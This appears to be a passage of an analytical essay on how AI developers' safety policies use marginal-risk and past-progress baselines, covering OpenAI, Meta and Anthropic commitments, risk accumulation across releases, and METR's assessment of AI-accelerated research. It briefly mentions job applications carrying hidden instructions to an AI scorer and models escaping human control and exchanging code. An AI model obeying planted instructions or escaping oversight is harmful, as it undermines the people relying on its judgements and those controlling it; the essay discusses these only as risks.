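The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the rival is weak by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 51% and still meet it. Nearly all the restraint comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

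Meta's clause takes effect earlier than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering a safeguard, but a rival's release could stop Meta's model from counting as critical at all, so Meta would have nothing to lower or announce. Meta's clause also uses the but-for test from the asbestos example. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that the catastrophe could have happened without its model.

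One company's decision can also affect what another's policy permits. When Meta decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, it considers the model's benefits, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that companies using Meta's models as a baseline could then weaken their own safeguards.

### Anthropic's move to industry-wide risk

Until February 2026, Anthropic's stated standard was based on absolute risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". A clause about rivals appeared in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar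 ones, though he grants that readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

In December, Anthropic's policy page still listed *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as the current version. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers. If one paused to add safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

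Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reverses the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguards already in place, but protection against model theft by a foreign state, for example, is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

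Three commitments depend directly on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that only Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
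| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The last commitment shows that a competitor can be a baseline for raising standards as well as lowering them. However, if even one competitor has such a model and can't show that it is safe, Anthropic is released from the commitment in the second row, and neither of the other two requires a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

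Anthropic still uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds, CB-2, which covers new biological and chemical weapons. The test is whether a model could replace the leading specialists a team would "otherwise" need, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". Without that date, models might never meet the threshold. Once one model could replace the specialists, a team would no longer need them, so the next model would add nothing by comparison. The CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, has no date or other stated baseline.

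Anthropic uses a fixed baseline when it assesses whether a model could help build a new weapon, but considers its rivals when it decides how far to go in response. This combination is sensible because the assessment still shows the danger even if the company decides that acting alone would achieve little.

### What Anthropic has to disclose

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from the industry as a whole. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must also describe:

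- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of continuing;
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Williams and Freund describe approval by the board and the Trust as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but under the current wording a minor role requires only the extra disclosure. The policy doesn't define "a major role".

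Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't make its models acceptably safe. They came to see it more favourably because, under the old policy, a company unwilling to fall behind would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, since that would trigger the escape clause. They would rather Anthropic admitted that it might proceed despite high risk. But they also note that a pause would have signalled to the world that the danger was serious, and that a report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't have the same effect.

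In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the August 2026 Risk Report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. The report concludes that the benefits of Anthropic's continued AI development outweigh its risks, citing among other things the company's safeguards, openness about risks and support for some safety laws. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these claims but adds that Anthropic can't be objective about them.

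### The case for a post-AI baseline

A safeguard on one model prevents little harm if malicious users can easily switch to an equally capable model without it. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Company A's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, while company B's equally capable model has no safeguards. If all 100 people know about B's model and can easily switch to it, they all get help whatever A does. A's safeguards would still inconvenience honest researchers and cost money without preventing any attacks.

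A post-AI baseline can also be easier to measure. An assessor can give two models the same tests, whereas a trial against a pre-AI baseline needs people who work without AI, who are becoming harder to find. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also have a commercial motive, since safeguards are expensive and slow to build, although this motive appears in none of the frameworks.

The marginal risk argument is most useful for deciding whether to release a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. In their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors asked how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They found too little evidence to answer for several kinds of misuse,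 including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

If a comparable open model already exists, releasing another probably adds little risk of misuse, because nobody can withdraw the first. A closed model is a much less reliable baseline. Suppose a company publishes its model's weights because a rival's closed model lacks safeguards. If the rival adds safeguards the following week, the company can't take its weights back, and its model becomes the most dangerous one available, even though the comparison was accurate on the day of the release.

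The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may reflect this difference. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies use open models as a baseline for *security* measures, which protect a model from theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than a free one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do the same for *safety* measures, which affect how a model behaves. The case for this is weaker because a chatbot can harm ordinary users who weren't looking for the most dangerous model.

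### Why a rival's model is a difficult baseline

To lower its safeguards without adding risk, a company has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that total risk would stay about the same. Williams and colleagues think the company could easily get each of these wrong.

Companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. To assess a rival's model, they may have to rely on published reports that use different tests or exaggerate performance. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, which helps, but such cooperation is voluntary. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because the rival may keep them secret and a tester who sees only the model's answers may miss some. Overestimating a rival's model or underestimating its safeguards is more serious than the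 opposite error, because it leads a company to think it can safely lower its own safeguards.

Even a correct assessment may not keep total risk the same. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold:

- would-be attackers know about the riskier model;
- they can switch to it with little trouble;
- they gain nothing by using both models together.

To see how much the first two matter, suppose only 60 of the 100 would-be attackers know about company B's model and can use it. The other 40 try company A's model, and its safeguards stop 38 of them, so 62 people get help. If company A drops its safeguards to match company B, all 100 get help. Company A's safeguards were therefore stopping 38 people, even though an equally capable model without safeguards was available. Fewer attackers might be able to use an open model than a chatbot, since they would need the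 hardware and skill to run it.

Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold. If one model is better at planning an experiment and another at writing code, an attacker might achieve more with both than with either alone.

Accidental harm depends on how many people use each model. Suppose company A's model has 500 million users and gives dangerous health advice to one in a million of them each year, while company B's has 50 million users and gives such advice to ten in a million. Each model causes 500 cases a year. If A relaxes its safeguards to B's level, its model causes 5,000, and the total rises from 1,000 to 5,500. A per-user comparison would show only that A's model is no worse than one already on the market.

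The risk of losing control of AI systems may also add up across companies. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

A company's own releases can also change the baseline. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report discusses how Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere: other developers train their models on Claude's outputs or use Claude in their research, ideas spread, and Anthropic's success attracts investment. If a rival's model exists partly because of Anthropic's earlier ones, treating it as a fixed part of the baseline leaves out some of the risk Anthropic caused. External regret has the same flaw when an opponent responds to the learner, because it treats the opponent's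 moves as fixed.

### Small contributions to a large risk

Some critics reject this approach as an excuse. They argue that a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly can't defend itself by pointing to another careless laboratory. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that an aviation regulator would hardly let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do know of one partial precedent for the approach. If several laboratories already study a virus, people may regard the added risk from one more as fairly low. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, whereas AI developers mostly regulate themselves.

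Critics also point out that there are only a few leading developers. If ten companies contribute equally to a small risk, each is responsible for about a tenth of it, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk of catastrophe may still be unacceptable. The usual reply is that large risks can't be divided this way, because once one company causes a catastrophe, the others can't add to the harm. The table assumes that each company independently has the same chance of causing a catastrophe.

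| Chance per company | Total risk with two companies | Total risk with three | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

The reply is correct, but it makes marginal risk look like a worse guide. The third company adds slightly less risk when catastrophe is almost certain than when it is unlikely. A rule that allowed any company to add up to 1 point would let the third company proceed in both cases.

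In the last row, a company that stopped alone would reduce the risk by only 0.9 points, but if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 99.9 points. The companies are in a similar position to two players who both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. This supports Anthropic's claim that there is a collective action problem, but it also means that the companies' individual marginal risks are a poor guide to what an agreement or a law could achieve.

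The independence assumption probably isn't realistic. If all the companies use similar technology, their models may fail for the same reason, so a third company adds even less risk than the table shows. But an extra competitor may make everyone hurry, which raises the risk from the first two as well.

Some defenders of the leading developers argue that the company they defend reduces total risk by doing safety research or setting a good example. If true, this is a stronger defence than saying the company adds only a little risk. But it requires evidence about how the industry would have developed without the company, which is much harder to establish than a comparison between two models.

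### Twelve releases, each 5% riskier than the last

With a post-AI baseline, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose there are twelve releases, and each raises the risk by 5% compared with the one before:

risk after twelve releases = starting risk × 1.05¹² ≈ starting risk × 1.80

| Release | Increase the developer reports | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
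| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 8th | 5% | 48% |
| 12th | 5% | 80% |

All twelve reports are accurate, yet risk has risen by 80%. If the chance of a catastrophe was 1% a year at the start, it is now about 1.8%. Four companies could reach this point with three releases each, every one adding only a small increase. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

Limiting how much risk each release may add doesn't stop risk from accumulating across releases. If each release may add up to 5% to the risk of the one before, a company can increase risk by 22% in a year with four releases and by 80% with twelve. It could also divide one large improvement into smaller steps, each within the limit. A limit on the total increase per year would remove the advantage of releasing more often, but somebody would have to divide the permitted increase among companies.

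Developers might not notice a 5% relative increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success from 12% to 12.6%, a trial would need about 47,000 people per group. With the group sizes researchers actually use, developers could test all twelve models and find no significant increase each time.

Drug trials that show only that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one can lead to a similar problem, known as "biocreep". Suppose a placebo cures 40% of patients and the original drug cures 70%. A new drug cures 65% and passes a large trial that allows it to be up to 10 points worse. If each later drug is tested only against the one before it and is also 5 points worse, the sixth new drug cures 40%, the same as the placebo. Regulators can prevent this by requiring each trial to use the best proven drug as its baseline, or by setting a minimum benefit over placebo.

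The drift may be harder to stop in AI than in medicine. A new drug can turn out better than its predecessor, which interrupts the decline. AI developers deliberately make each model more capable, so they have to improve safeguards just to keep risk constant. Doctors can also return to the original drug, but nobody can recall an open model. And a drug regulator sees every application, while no single body has to approve every AI release.

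A fixed baseline makes the accumulated risk visible. If the limit were 20% above the starting point, the first three releases would stay within it and the fourth would exceed it. This may be unfair to the fourth developer, which adds the same 5% as the others but would be the only one that had to stop. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. But each developer can reduce only the risk from its own models, so enforcing a shared limit would require an agreement or a regulator.

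The drift can also happen suddenly. If one developer abandons its safeguards, the others may all lower theirs at once to stay competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race, but it would still let OpenAI move most of the way to the rival's level.

Companies have some selfish reasons to resist weakening their safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that weaker safeguards could damage public trust. They could also increase legal liability, because a company that once protected people against a risk can hardly claim later that the risk was unforeseeable.

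### When the baseline is an unmeasured human process

Marginal risk is also useful to organisations that want to replace human work with AI. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare an AI system with an existing process when nobody knows which of its past decisions were correct. The right answer may be unknowable, take years to emerge or cost too much to find. Sometimes an organisation could find it but prefers not to check its own staff. MARIA therefore compares the two processes in three other ways:

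- *Predictability* is how consistent the results are when someone repeats a task or rewords it.
- *Capability* includes performance on standard tests, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost.
- *Interaction dominance* is how well one system does against the other in structured games, such as trying to change its opponent's mind.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two on an organisation that evaluates applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third person steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation wanted to replace one of the two scorers with a language model.

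The model gave similar scores across ten evaluations of the same application, though it was slightly more sensitive than people to changes in wording. Its scores were also at a systematically different level, and they matched human reviewers' scores less closely than those reviewers' scores matched each other. Replacing a person with the model changed how often a third reviewer was needed. Reviews became faster, but some results seemed to favour large suppliers, and using the model created new security problems, such as applications containing hidden instructions to the AI.

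These measurements show that the new process is different, but not whether it is safer, because a reviewer can be consistently wrong. If two human reviewers share a prejudice against small firms, an unbiased model will look unreliable because it disagrees with them, while a model that has learned the same prejudice will look reliable. Chen and colleagues try to rule out the second case by assuming that the model hasn't learned to copy the faults in the organisation's past decisions.

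They also assume that the human process has a tolerable level of risk. They acknowledge that people usually accept such processes because nothing has gone badly wrong or no better alternative exists, not because anyone has measured the risk. Finally, they assume that AI brings no new kinds of risk that overwhelm existing safeguards, but the security problems in their own study call this into question.

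MARIA's rule is that one system is better than another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. The model was faster but introduced new security risks, so if both measures count, the rule would not rank either process above the other. Chen and colleagues stopped before that stage of the method. The rule is suitably cautious because it prevents an organisation from presenting a gain in speed as an improvement in safety.

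The rate of agreement between two processes doesn't by itself show whether decisions have improved or got worse. Suppose an organisation accepts or rejects 100 applications, and the process with AI reverses 10 of the original decisions. The two processes agree on 90% of decisions whether those 10 were all mistakes, in which case AI removed 10 errors, or all correct, in which case it added 10. Chen and colleagues recommend saving expensive expert checks for critical or high-risk disagreements. If experts could establish the right answer in all 10 cases, they would know how many errors AI added or removed. The other 90 decisions are the same under both processes, so they don't affect that difference, though experts still wouldn't know how many of them were wrong.

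## Past progress as the baseline for AI-accelerated research

A developer can also use its own past pace of progress as a baseline. AI models now do some of the research at the companies that build them, so each model may help produce the next one sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a large enough speed-up as a capability threshold, because faster AI research could very quickly bring about every other danger on its list, such as new biological weapons. For example, a dangerous model might be four years away at the old pace, and the safeguards against it three years away. If the pace doubles, the model arrives after two years, a year before the safeguards, unless AI speeds up the safety work too.

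To call progress "faster", a company has to choose a reference rate. It could use last year's pace or the fastest pace in its history, which are both on record, or it could estimate the pace it would have today if its researchers worked without AI.

### Anthropic's definition

As of July 2026, a company model could meet Anthropic's threshold by being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has four conditions:

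- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
- The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, sustained over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
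- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The new rate has to be double both reference rates, so the higher one sets the threshold. If Anthropic would expect to gain 15 points a year on some index without AI, but once sustained 18, the threshold is 36 points a year. The three-generation rule prevents one unusually good release from setting the threshold. A higher threshold delays the warning, which is a drawback in a rule meant to give companies time to prepare.

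Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, a company triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two years at that rate give a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold scaleup in one year, not 18-fold.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Computing power and better algorithms normally each contribute a factor of 3 a year, so two years of progress amount to a factor of 81. If computing power still only triples in one year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers'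 labour and on computing power for experiments. In this model, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same computing power would take nine times as much labour. Doubling the labour would raise the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 and the overall pace by about 21%.

Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that AI may now be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about 10, and notes that staff informally report about 12. Such self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and for counting one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed that the survey showed this.

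### The earlier wording

Anthropic's February 2026 policy instead used a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, as its baseline. Its threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress from that period into one. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously also had a lower threshold, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used nearly the same period as the 2026 policy. In it, METR asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

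A fixed past period is easy to use as a baseline and, if it is early enough, contains little AI-assisted research. But progress can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration on several measures that seemed to coincide with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Suppose an index rose by 8 points a year until 2024 and by 16 afterwards, entirely because people had invented reasoning models. Compared with the earlier period, progress has already doubled without any help from AI. Under the July wording, 16 becomes the fastest rate achieved without AI, and the threshold rises to 32. The disadvantage is that Anthropic now has to judge when AI's contribution became significant, which a calendar date didn't require.

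### METR's assessment

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that since October 2025 AECI scores have grown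 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers statistical uncertainty within one analysis. Other choices of models and methods change the estimate too:

| Comparison | Current rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's estimate before METR added recent internal models | About 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
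| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The second figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which argues that a single jump with the Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results of the public models but not those of the unreleased ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. A jump and a faster trend look alike over a few months, but only a faster trend would make each later model arrive further ahead of the old schedule.

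METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is relevant to the last of Anthropic's four conditions.

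Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might still disagree. The published AECI figures support an acceleration of some size, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that AI caused most of it.

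### A reference period that is too fast or too slow

AI coding tools were already common before October 2025, so METR's reference period probably includes some AI-assisted research. This makes the measured acceleration smaller than the full effect of AI. Suppose a company would progress at 10 points a year without AI. During the reference period AI raises this to 12, and the rate is now 22:

measured acceleration = 22 / 12 ≈ 1.8

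acceleration compared with no AI = 22 / 10 = 2.2

The company falls short of a threshold of 2 by the first calculation and passes it by the second. More generally, the measured figure has to be multiplied by the factor by which AI had already raised the reference rate. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% during METR's reference period, and the rate without AI has stayed the same, METR's 1.9 becomes 2.09.

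The error grows if a company keeps moving the reference period forward. If progress runs at 10, 12, 22 and 40 points in successive years, no year doubles the one before, yet the pace has quadrupled. The same drift occurs with the twelve releases that each added 5% to risk. Anthropic's wording avoids it by excluding periods with significant AI contributions from the baseline.

The reference period could also have been unusually slow. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the first acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models may therefore have sped up mostly because the company began using the training method behind reasoning models later.

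In a hypothetical example, one company's rate of progress rises from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and another's rises from 10 to 20 points a year in 2025. The second company has doubled its own rate but is only 25% faster than the first has been since 2024. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate "we've observed", which leaves unclear whether a rival's progress counts.

METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, but METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, accepting that other factors influenced the late-2025 acceleration, but they differ over why the faster pace has lasted. METR attributes that mostly to AI, while OpenAI's earlier acceleration suggests that a new training method can sustain a faster pace for some time. The evidence that might settle the question has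 been redacted.

### The rate without AI

Nobody can now observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, because its researchers use AI throughout their work and the company has no control group. It could ask one team to stop using AI for a year, but that team would still build on code, data and ideas that AI had helped other teams produce. If the whole company stopped using AI, it would fall behind its rivals.

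Past progress is only a rough substitute for the progress people would make today without AI. Before AI helped much, the company had fewer researchers and less computing power, but it also had easier problems left to solve. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so people working without AI today might progress more slowly than they did in 2024. In that case, a comparison with 2024 understates what AI contributes.

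METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would be roughly 1.2 without AI, so the current pace is twice the historical rate but only about 1.67 times the counterfactual one. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. By this calculation it had not, if the rate Anthropic "would expect" means the rate it would have now without AI. Both conclusions are compatible with METR's central estimates, and the uncertainty in those estimates is larger than the difference between these two ratios.

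### "Less than a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

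METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". This criticism is fair because the public statement, though accurate about the central estimate, omitted that the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. If AI had already added 2% to the reference rate behind the 1.97, the corrected figure would be above 2.

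METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold for rapid progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily make the current models dangerous, because it is meant to warn about the models that might soon follow.

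### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective investors. The company attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

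The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. Benchmark scores reflect research that the company has already finished, and it takes several models to establish a trend. If a company's pace has doubled and it waits a year to be sure, it will have made as much progress in that year as it used to make in two. In the October 26 version of the filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

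Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to further security and monitoring work, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development, but not to an automatic pause. Relying on expectations makes the warning earlier but harder to check, because both sides of the comparison are now estimates. The rate of progress with AI is a forecast, and the rate without it is a counterfactual. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when, so outsiders have no published forecast to compare with the results.
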